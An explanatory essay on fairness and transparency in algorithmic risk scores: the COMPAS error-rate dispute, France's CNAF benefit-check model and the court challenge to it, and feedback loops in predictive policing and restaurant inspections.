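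ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above "low" as a prediction that the person will reoffend within two years. It gives these figures for Black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
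| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher score (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of people with a higher score who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that these rates ignored a difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. The company's standard required a given score to mean the same for everyone, which is roughly what the last row of the table shows.

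Both sides had their arithmetic right, and a short calculation explains how. Call a group's base rate p. Let s be the share of its reoffenders who get a higher score, and v the share of its higher-scoring people who reoffend. Reoffenders with a higher score then make up p × s of the group. For each of them there are (1 − v)/v people with a higher score who do not reoffend. Dividing those false alarms by the share of the group that does not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

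false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

In ProPublica's data, p is 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. If a tool had s and v both at 60% for each group, its false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. No imperfect tool can equalise all three measures while the base rates differ. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and publishing the formula would not have settled that choice.

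The formula did matter for testing whether COMPAS gave higher scores to Black defendants than to white defendants of the same age and with the same record. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, after allowing for age, past crimes and other factors. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that ProPublica's analysis went wrong because the formula was secret.

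Northpointe's guide for practitioners contained an equation in which each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues checked this by plotting the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. These points would form a straight line if the guide were right, but the general score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

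The bend matters because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. An analysis that handles age wrongly can attribute an effect of age to race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect, adding race hardly improved their predictions of what remained.

Their criticism of ProPublica is a little overstated. They write that its regression assumed a straight-line relationship with age, but ProPublica's published results use three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Scores still fall with age inside each band, so the regression could attribute some of the effect of age to race, but this mistake is smaller than the one they describe. They also had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use that feed into COMPAS, and they concede that they cannot verify their reconstruction. Both sides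 had to guess because the COMPAS formula is not published.

The secrecy did not prevent anyone from calculating the error rates, which requires only scores and outcomes. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, compared with 21 points for COMPAS, so age may account for part of the COMPAS gap. People can still disagree about whether it is fair to count age, but a rule this simple lets them see how age is counted.

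Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was only an informal description and that every agency using COMPAS had full access to the scoring process. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered that defendants did not have that access. They also said they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

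Publishing the data also allowed others to find a mistake in it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that, among people scored less than two years before the data ended, ProPublica had removed those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and also lowers the share of higher-scoring people who reoffended. The false positive rates stay the same because they count only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Many researchers had used the faulty data before Barenstein found the mistake.

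Researchers are still making new findings from the same records. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) studied how soon defendants were rearrested, not only whether they were rearrested within two years. Among defendants with the same risk level, they found no racial difference in rearrests in the first months. In the low-risk group, a difference became detectable after about nine months, so whether COMPAS meets Northpointe's own standard of fairness depends partly on how long researchers follow the defendants.

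## Reading published weights: the French family-benefit risk score

On 15 January 2026, France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, published the programs and weights of the model it uses to choose households for checks, but no case records. This is roughly the opposite of what outsiders had in the COMPAS dispute. Anyone with the CNAF files can work out what raises a household's score and by how much. The files alone don't show how often officials check a particular group, which matters in a court case in which 25 organisations want the model banned.

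### An overpayment of 600 euros

CNAF's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. The benefits include housing aid, a minimum income known as the RSA, and an activity bonus for people in low-paid work. Recipients themselves report much of the information used to calculate the payments, and the rules are complicated, so mistakes are common. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the agency's explanatory note on the model, defines the target as an overpayment of at least 600 euros that lasts at least six months. The model is a logistic regression, like Chicago's. Of the files in the sample CNAF used to fit it, 18% contained such an overpayment.

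The target does not separate fraud from honest mistakes. In 2024, only 7% of the checks prompted by the previous version of the model found fraud. The target also leaves out underpayments, although they made up a quarter of the money corrected through all types of checks that year. CNAF (2025) told its ethics committee that recipients and local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments.

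The target's 600-euro threshold by itself raises the scores of households that receive larger benefits, because households on small benefits are less likely to be overpaid by that much. The minutes of an ethics committee working group, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), record a question about the effect of a 1,000-euro threshold. Answering it would have required building another complete model, a disproportionate amount of work according to the minutes. Outsiders cannot test it either, because they don't have the training data.

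Local offices made 31.5 million checks in 2024, and 92% of these were automatic corrections based on data from other organisations. The previous version of the model prompted 166,000 checks, less than 1% of the total. But it prompted 46% of the 91,000 home visits, which are carried out by sworn agents with special powers. CNAF's figures are not quite consistent. CNAF says a third of the 166,000 checks were home visits, which would be about 55,000, but 46% of 91,000 is about 42,000, or a quarter of those checks.

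### Two sub-models and one score

The model has two parts because of a reform to income declarations. People on the RSA or the activity bonus declare their income every three months. CNAF now pre-fills these declarations with figures from employers and social protection bodies. It started in five areas in October 2024 and went nationwide in March 2025. A check usually covers the previous two years, so for now it can include months from before and after the reform.

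A before-reform sub-model with 17 inputs scores the earlier months, and an after-reform sub-model with 11 inputs scores the later ones. The final score is an average of the two results, weighted by the number of months each covers. At the start of January 2026, 14 of the previous 24 months fell before the reform in most of France. If the before-reform sub-model gave a household 30% and the after-reform one gave it 50%, the final score would be (14 × 30 + 10 × 50)/24, or about 38%. From March 2027, only the after-reform sub-model will be used.

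CNAF fitted both sub-models to a random sample of 12,000 files and will keep the weights fixed for several years. It left out gender, nationality, address, earlier checks and disputes, and nearly all records of how people deal with the agency, such as website logins and phone calls. CNAF kept a sensitive input only if benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. For instance, it kept some inputs about children's ages because several family benefits stop when a child reaches a certain age. Inputs about benefits for disabled people passed this test, but CNAF later dropped them for statistical reasons.

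CNAF slightly overstates these exclusions. French law prohibits discrimination on 26 grounds, including family situation. In its explanatory note, CNAF says it discarded all the corresponding variables at the outset, apart from those on economic situation. According to the working group's minutes from two months earlier, it discarded "almost all" of them. The published list still includes whether a household has a child over 19 and whether the recipient's partner is out of work, both of which concern family situation.

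### Working out a comparison

CNAF's note lists an odds ratio for every category of every input. It also gives the share of the sample in each category, and the share of those households that had a target overpayment. Some of the larger and smaller ratios are:

| Household's situation | Odds ratio before reform | Odds ratio after reform | Share of sample | Share of these with a target overpayment |
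|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity bonus above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7% | 42% |
| Total benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5% | 33% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 6% | 32% |
| Partner out of work | 1.3 | 1.3 | 8% | 29% |
| Repeated downward corrections to pre-filled income | not used | 2.9 | 5% | 48% |
| Both partners working | 0.8 | 0.8 | 24% | 8% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 4% |
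| Legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 6% |

In the after-reform sub-model, a household with the first three characteristics in the table has odds 2.6 × 2.1 × 2.9 = 15.8 times those of a household with no activity bonus, no child over 19 and benefits below 200 euros a month, if everything else is the same. The exact figure could be anywhere from about 15 to 17 because the note rounds its ratios to one decimal place, but the programs contain the weights themselves.

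The note doesn't give the starting value, b₀, so a reader needs the programs to turn the odds into a probability. The household in the example would have a risk of about 45% if the comparison household's risk were 5%, and about 64% if it were 10%.

CNAF confuses odds with probability in its note. It writes that repeated corrections to pre-filled income increase the risk score by a factor of 2.9, which would take a household from 40% to 116%. The factor applies to the odds, so the score would rise to 66%.

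The inputs also overlap, so some comparisons involve households that cannot exist. The activity bonus counts towards total benefits, so a household that gets more than 250 euros of it cannot receive less than 200 euros overall. The bonus's odds ratio of 2.6 therefore always combines with a ratio for total benefits, which is at least the 1.8 for benefits between 200 and 1,400 euros. Together they multiply the odds by at least 4.7.

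A ratio also differs from the raw gap between groups. In the sample, 42% of households with a large activity bonus had a target overpayment, compared with 11% of those with no bonus. Their odds were therefore almost six times as high, but the bonus has a ratio of 2.7 in the before-reform sub-model. The rest of the gap comes from other traits these households tend to share, such as higher total benefits.

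The ratio of 2.9 for corrections is perhaps the most questionable one in the list. It applies to people who, in at least two quarterly declarations, lowered the pre-filled income by more than 150 euros a month on average, if a specialist unit has not verified the change. CNAF's sample covers October 2021 to March 2023, before CNAF began pre-filling declarations, so it apparently estimated the ratio by comparing people's declared income with their employers' figures. But someone who sees the employer's figure and changes it may have a good reason, and may be less likely to be wrong than someone who never saw it. The effect is probably limited for now, since CNAF (2026) reports that recipients approve 96% of pre-filled declarations without asking for changes.

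### From a score to a check

The 15.8 in the example does not mean that officials check such households 15.8 times as often. Nor does it apply to the final score, which still depends partly on the before-reform sub-model, and that sub-model gives the same three characteristics a combined ratio of 7.7.

Readers also can't tell from the note how many such households there are, because it gives the share with each characteristic (7%, 6% and 5%) but not how often the three occur together. If the characteristics were unrelated, about 2,900 of the 13.8 million households would have all three. If they overlapped as much as possible, 690,000 would. Finding out which groups fill the top of the list requires records that show each household's characteristics together.

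Local staff decide how to handle the households at the top of the list. They work in descending order of risk, but CNAF says they also use other information and plan home visits to save travel. After a check, a household's score cannot prompt another one for 24 months. Before March 2026, this period was 12 or 18 months.

Figures from the court case show that scores and checks are only loosely connected. *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 brief by the organisations' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, cites a table that CNAF gave the court about the previous version. Within a year, officials checked 28% of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, 54% between 0.7 and 0.8, 60% between 0.8 and 0.9, and 63% above 0.9. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh objects that the table mixes different kinds of check and combines local offices that stop at different points on their lists.

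The working group's minutes contain evidence for both sides. They cite the 37% of files scoring above 0.9 that nobody checked within a year as a sign that the decisions are not automatic. But they also report that officials check almost all of the 1% of files with the highest scores. These statements are hard to reconcile unless far more than 1% of files score above 0.9, and the minutes do not give that share.

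### CNAF's study of the highest scores

In October 2025 CNAF's statistics department gave the ethics committee a study of who was at the top of the list. Some of the organisations in the case have seats on the committee, and their lawyer submitted the study to the court. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's brief gives these figures for the previous version of the model:

| Households | Share of all recipient households | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of checks prompted by scores in 2024 |
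|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the activity bonus | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receiving the RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Three or more children | 11% | 19% | 24% |
| One foreign adult | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two foreign adults | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Two French adults | 29% | 16% | 17% |

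Neither version of the model used nationality as an input. Foreign households are still over-represented, presumably because they differ in the benefits they receive and in other inputs. Readers could not have seen this over-representation from the weights. The brief's separate figures for people from outside the European Union look less reliable. It lists couples with both partners from outside the EU as 6.8% of recipients, but all foreign couples as only 4%. The 6.8% may be a share of couples rather than of all households.

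Readers can use the last column to estimate how often officials check a group. About 81,000 of the 166,000 checks in 2024 were on single parents, and there are about 2.2 million single-parent households. Their rate was therefore about 3.7%, roughly five times the 0.7% rate for everyone else.

Single parents are about twice as likely as other recipients to have a target overpayment, not five times as likely. According to the working group's minutes, 31% of single parents had one, against 18% of all recipients, which implies about 15.5% for the others. The figures come from different years, but the gap between twofold and fivefold is too large for that to explain much of it. Officials use the score to select only about 1% of households for checks, so a group whose members often have several risk factors can dominate the top of the list even if its average risk is only moderately higher.

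The minutes record agreement with this reasoning and a suggestion that more checks would spread the burden. If officials checked 1% of households, about half of those checked would be single-parent households. If they checked 5%, the share would fall to between 40% and 43%. The share would be fairer, but the number of single-parent households checked would rise from about 69,000 to almost 300,000.

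Single parents' share of the highest scores has changed little in the new version. They made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under the previous version, compared with 43% under the new before-reform sub-model and 40% under the after-reform one. It is not yet known whether their share of actual checks has also changed little. The working group thought it difficult to assume that staff would use the new scores as they had used the old ones, and CNAF plans to track which groups staff check.

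### The versions before 2026

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights organisation, had asked CNAF for the model's source code years earlier. CNAF refused to release the version in use, and in December 2022 the national commission on access to documents accepted the refusal because disclosure might help people commit fraud. In 2023 CNAF released parts of older versions, which La Quadrature du Net analysed for their inputs and odds ratios.

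The 2014 version gave an odds ratio of 1.85 to recipients who had been through a recent separation, divorce or bereavement. It also counted how many emails recipients had sent and on how many days they had logged in to the website over 18 months. The 2026 version uses none of these inputs but keeps the one for a child over 19, which had an odds ratio of 1.55 in the 2014 version.

Neither release included the version that CNAF built in 2018 and used from late 2019 until the end of 2025. The organisations had a technical manual for it but not its weights. According to *Mémoire en observations*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's brief of 30 January 2026, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of that version in court five days after it published the new one. La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 version again on 28 January and had received no answer by the date of the brief.

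The missing 2018 version matters because the case is about CNAF's refusal, in September 2024, to stop using the model, and that version was in use at the time. The published weights belong to its successor, so the organisations rely on them mainly for the fallback argument that the refusal became unlawful in January 2026, even if it was lawful before.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more, among them trade unions and European rights groups, have since joined. They argue that the model discriminates directly through its inputs and indirectly through its effects, and that it breaks European data protection law.

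For the claim of direct discrimination, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh picks out the published inputs that relate to a protected ground and have an odds ratio above 1. These include a partner out of work, a child over 19, the RSA and the activity bonus. The program also shows that the inputs for children who are students or out of work apply only above age 16, a detail missing from CNAF's note.

This use of the weights is technically weak because an odds ratio above or below 1 cannot show by itself whether the model treats a group badly. The ratio compares a category with a baseline that CNAF chose, and the baseline always has a ratio of 1. If the baseline had been couples in which both partners work, almost all single parents would have a ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and no household's score would change. The working group made the same mistake in CNAF's favour when it concluded that the input adds no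 risk for single parents because 98% of them fall into the baseline category.

The organisations also seem to have misread one input. The before-reform sub-model has a ratio of 1.9 linked to child maintenance, which Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh presents as discrimination based on family situation. But the ratio is the same whether people declared that they received maintenance or declared that they did not, and the second group is half the sample, far too many to be separated parents. The input more likely identifies everyone who has to file quarterly declarations, which is anyone on the RSA or the activity bonus. That would support an argument about economic vulnerability better than one about family.

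CNAF answers that the inputs follow from benefit rules. It needs information about a household's income and children to calculate payments, and it says that errors are more likely where the rules are complicated. This explanation is convincing for the activity bonus, which requires frequent declarations of many kinds of income. It is weaker for households with a child who is a student, for which CNAF cites students' frequent changes of address, status and seasonal jobs.

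Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that using a characteristic to choose whom to check disadvantages people, while using it to calculate a payment does not. The December brief adds that the government itself made the rules complicated, and that this complexity cannot justify checking poorer people more.

The claim of indirect discrimination has stronger evidence, which comes from CNAF's study. CNAF's own statisticians wrote the study, and it covers all recipients in 2024, so it has no sampling error, though CNAF told the court that it was neither reliable nor significant. For the previous version of the score, the study also includes figures on actual checks, and most of the groups at issue make up a slightly larger share of those checks than of the top 5% of scores. For that version, this addresses the usual objection to studies of high scores, which is that officials may not check the people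 who have them.

In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, France's public rights ombudsperson, told the court that there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, which left CNAF to justify the difference in treatment, and that CNAF had not done so. It also thought that the court could not expect the organisations to produce details of a model they had no access to. La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes this opinion as confirming serious discrimination, which goes further than the passages quoted in its lawyer's brief. The brief says that the ombudsperson saw no legitimate aim in the checks, but it quotes the ombudsperson describing protecting public money and fighting fraud as legitimate objectives. The ombudsperson doubted whether checking some groups more was a necessary and appropriate way to pursue them.

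CNAF also argues that any other way of choosing households would burden other people. Random selection, or selection by the size of payments, would mean more checks on households with no income, which make fewer mistakes because they have little to declare. This is a fair point about those households, but it doesn't apply to most of the groups in the study. Under random selection, single parents would face about 16% of these checks instead of 49%. Random selection would also find fewer overpayments per check, and CNAF plans to measure the difference.

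The data protection claim depends on whether calculating a score counts as a decision. EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA could be such a decision. CNAF says that its staff decide whom to check and that a check only requires people to answer questions. The ombudsperson, however, considered checks intrusive and stigmatising for recipients. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh adds that CNAF would not need to process so much personal data to produce the scores if they had no real influence on checks.

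The organisations want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, which could rule for the whole EU. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État told them that written arguments would close at the end of the month, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in the spring. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has since held the hearing or given a judgment. According to CNAF's press material from April 2026, the new model has been in use since January.

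## Checking for feedback loops

CNAF's published weights describe its model at one moment, but some faults, such as feedback loops, develop only as an agency uses a model. The agency sends inspectors or police to places with high scores, staff record what they find there, and those records raise the places' next scores. Places with low scores get few visits, so their problems go unrecorded. After several rounds, the data can seem to confirm the model even if the first scores were wrong.

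### An urn with two colours of ball

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. The department adds another ball of the same colour only if the officer finds a crime.

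Call the numbers of balls n_A and n_B, and the chances that a visit turns up a crime λ_A and λ_B. The update rule for one day is then:

chance of adding a red ball = n_A/(n_A + n_B) × λ_A

chance of adding a black ball = n_B/(n_A + n_B) × λ_B

The aim is for each district to get a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, so each should get half. The first few days might go like this:

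| Day | Officer goes to | Finds a crime | Red balls | Black balls | Chance of a patrol in A next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | Yes | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | A | No | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 3 | 2 | 60% |

The officer visits A too often, and those visits add enough red balls to keep A's share the same, on average, from one day to the next, so the rule doesn't correct it toward 50%. The share eventually settles at a level that depends largely on early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, A will probably end up with 50% to 70% of the patrols.

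### When one district has slightly more crime

Ensign and colleagues proved that if the crime rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols regardless of chance, even when the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. With those rates, B's pile of balls grows a tenth faster than A's in percentage terms, like a savings account with a higher interest rate, so A's pile eventually becomes a negligible part of the total.

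With such a small difference, reaching that outcome takes a very long time. If each district starts with 100 balls and we ignore chance, then by the time A's balls have grown tenfold to 1,000, B's have grown by a factor of 10^1.1 to about 1,260. B then gets 56% of the patrols, although it has 52% of the crime. B does not get two thirds of the patrols until the urn holds about 300,000 balls.

Larger differences between the rates have an effect much sooner. With rates of 10% and 20%, B's pile grows a hundredfold while A's grows tenfold, and B gets 91% of the patrols instead of 67%. Discarding old records also speeds up the feedback, because each new find is then a larger share of the urn.

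Ensign and colleagues ran a version in which every ball had a 1% chance of being discarded each day, using figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and the second-highest with 379, while estimates of actual drug use put them at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share approached 100%. The same happened when they paired it with a randomly chosen area that had only seven recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day.

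### Giving less weight to places visited often

The correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find in places they visit often. After an officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds a new ball for that crime only if the second ball is the other colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B.

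If an officer visits A on 900 of 1,000 days and B on the other 100, and the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer makes 90 finds in A and 11 in B. The raw records therefore make A look about eight times as bad. After the correction, about 9 finds from A and 9.9 from B remain, which is the true ratio of 10 to 11. A related method from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, keeps every record but divides each one by the chance of a visit to that area. That gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B, which is the same ratio.

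Both methods require the department to know how likely it was to visit each place at the time. Neither works for a district that police never visit, because there are no finds to reweight.

Residents of both districts also report crimes to the police, regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. If reported crimes and crimes found by officers count equally, their formula gives the busiest Oakland area about 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. When that area is paired with the random area, it gets about 66% instead of 61.0%. These errors are modest, but the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction might also fail if this assumption doesn't hold.

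### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland figures came from Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, who had tested a commercial algorithm on the city's drug records. PredPol, the company behind it, was one of the few in the business to have published its method in a peer-reviewed journal, so outsiders could run it without the company's help. The method divides a city into small squares and estimates the crime rate in each square at time t:

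λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of past recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime raises the estimate for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ is the number of follow-on crimes expected from each crime, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Police then patrol the squares with the highest estimates.

To estimate drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

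They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it picked each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. This part of the study shows that the algorithm reproduces a skew in its data, which can happen without a feedback loop.

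To test for a feedback loop, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed in every targeted square and fed the extra crimes into the next day's predictions. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the rest grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption, so the experiment shows how the predictions would change if patrols uncovered more crime, but not whether patrols do.

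Publishing the method also led to a possible fix. Lum and Isaac shared their code and data with Ensign and colleagues, who simulated a year of PredPol's predictions 300 times for the same pairs of areas. The patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct values. When Ensign and colleagues filtered what officers found before passing it to the algorithm, the shares fluctuated around the correct values. The filter required no change to the algorithm, so a police department could in principle apply it itself.

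### The developers' reply

Critics called the Oakland study hypothetical. One of them, Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, objected that Oakland did not use the software and that police do not usually apply it to drug crime, according to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was the useful case because health surveys measure it independently. She added that if police find extra crime where the algorithm sends them, the data become unrepresentative even if they were representative at the start.

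*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, raises a more substantial objection. It points out that most predictive policing tools use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, so any loop would lead police towards places where residents call them. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but their point is consistent with the urn model, in which reports weaken the loop considerably.

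There is also data from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received daily maps of 20 small target areas, drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days, but arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

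The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It is much weaker evidence about feedback loops, because it compared algorithm days with analyst days and did not track whether patrols became more concentrated over time. Dividing arrests by recorded crime could hide a loop, because patrols that uncover more crime raise both numbers. Brantingham and colleagues concede that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds the algorithm arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

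Brantingham's *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* argues that prejudice can also lower an area's score. An officer who takes a victim less seriously may record a burglary as vandalism, and the area then gets too few patrols. In his simulations, deleting crimes from a set of 620 had little effect on the estimates until about 20% were gone, while adding more than 5% gave some cause for concern. But he added and deleted crimes at random, and acknowledges that the results might differ if one record made the next more likely, as in Lum and Isaac's feedback loop.

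### Evidence from real patrols and from Baltimore

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied whether patrols raise or lower an area's next score in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes used for its predictions, which changed where officers were told to patrol. The software kept generating predictions from the original set of crimes in the background, so Jabri could compare areas of similar risk with and without the extra patrols.

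Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 target areas. Some evidence suggested that they also increased recorded traffic incidents. A model that uses burglaries may therefore correct itself, since patrols that deter burglary lower the area's next score. If the model used traffic offences instead, patrols would raise the score. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the types of crime in the data, which makes both Lum and Isaac's worry about drug crime and the developers' defence of reported crime more plausible. A self-correcting loop does not make a system fair, however, since the patrols disproportionately affected arrests of Black people.

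In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest, does any better. Their simulation replayed 300 days of Baltimore's crime records, starting in January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers there had a 75% chance. Each day's officers were allocated using only crimes that officers had detected or, in some settings, that residents had reported.

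Patrols became more concentrated under both approaches. PredPol had the highest average detection rate in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their share of police. Semsar and colleagues say in their summary that predictive policing amplified bias faster, but their detailed results are more mixed. In five settings, this racial gap changed fastest under a hot-spot method that used only the past month's records. In some settings, policing shifted towards white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

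The replay kept the crimes fixed, so simulated patrols could not prevent any. It therefore could not show the self-correction that Jabri's results suggest. Using crime reports does not remove every bias either. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime warranted.

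Most evidence from deployed systems shows where predictions fall. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes an earlier analysis of 38 jurisdictions, which found that PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. That pattern could come from a feedback loop, from records that were skewed at the start or from real differences in crime. Telling these causes apart requires data on how the predictions changed as police patrolled the predicted areas.

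### Chicago's restaurants

Chicago's restaurant model predicts something the agency's own staff decide, which researchers warn against. An inspector chooses whether to cite a violation, just as a police officer chooses whether to make an arrest. But Kannan and colleagues consider the risk of a loop lower in Chicago because the scores only change the order of visits. Inspectors still visit the restaurants at the bottom of the list and record what they find, whereas in the urn model of policing, a district that the officer never visits adds no data.

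This is a strong safeguard only if the department inspects every restaurant on the list, which its backlog makes doubtful. If inspectors were more likely to miss restaurants that the model rated low-risk, those restaurants would gradually disappear from the records, including any that it had rated wrongly.

Inspectors' judgement could also start a loop. Inspectors do not see the scores, but Kannan and colleagues point out that they may guess that a restaurant early in the schedule has priority and be stricter with it. If this turns a clean report into a critical violation, the citation multiplies the restaurant's odds by 1.53 the next time the city scores it. That would raise a 14% risk to 20% and move the restaurant up the list again. Kannan and colleagues did not measure this effect. It would probably be weaker than the policing loop because the model uses only the last inspection, so one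 clean report removes the increase.

The published weights cannot contain this effect, since the developers fitted them to inspections from before the department adopted the model, but retraining could introduce it. Kannan and colleagues recommended reusing past inspections to refit the model to the 2018 food code, but the scores had influenced the order of many of those inspections. If inspectors had been stricter with prioritised restaurants, the refitted model would probably put too much weight on past violations.

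One test would be to compare how often the same inspector cites similar restaurants early and late in a cycle. City staff could run this test, but outsiders cannot because the city withholds the inspectors' identities and the dates of its cycles.

### CNAF's random sample

CNAF's training data is better protected against a feedback loop. The 12,000 files came from two annual surveys, each of which checked 6,000 households chosen at random, so a household's score did not affect its chance of being included. When France's national audit court certifies the agency's accounts, it also examines whether the surveys are representative.

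CNAF says that it will not update the weights from later checks and that this rules out feedback loops. It does rule out loops in which each round of checks changes the weights, but earlier checks may already have affected the current weights. The previous version was guiding checks during the period that the sample covers, so some high-scoring households had already had their errors corrected. This could make similar households look slightly less risky. Any such effect is probably small, since the scores prompt checks on only about 1% of households a year, and it would weaken a loop.

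Scores can also change while the weights stay fixed, because CNAF recalculates every household's score monthly. Leaving earlier checks out of the inputs prevents the most obvious kind of loop, but a check can change other facts about a household. One input in the before-reform sub-model concerns people who have gone on and off the RSA. If a check led an office to suspend someone's RSA and later restore it, the interruption might raise that person's score. The 24-month gap between checks limits how quickly this could repeat.

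Weights that stay fixed for years become outdated as the benefit rules change. CNAF fitted the previous version to data from October 2015 to March 2017, so its weights never reflected the reforms to the activity bonus in 2019 and housing aid in 2021. CNAF will eventually have to refit the current version too, and it can use the annual random survey to do so without relying on checks that the scores prompted.

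### What an agency has to publish

Anyone checking for a feedback loop needs to know how the agency selected its training cases, because a loop depends on why staff examined those cases and not others. The dates and number of cases are not enough. If the model's scores influenced the selection, the agency should publish the probability each case had of being selected at the time. Without those probabilities, outsiders cannot apply Ensign and colleagues' correction.

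They also need the date of each retraining and the period the data cover. According to Brantingham, police software typically re-estimates its model for every shift, so a loop could repeat hundreds of times a year. The agency should also identify which inputs can change because of what its own staff find. PredPol's estimates rise after every recorded crime, so fixing the parameters θ and ω would not stop a loop.

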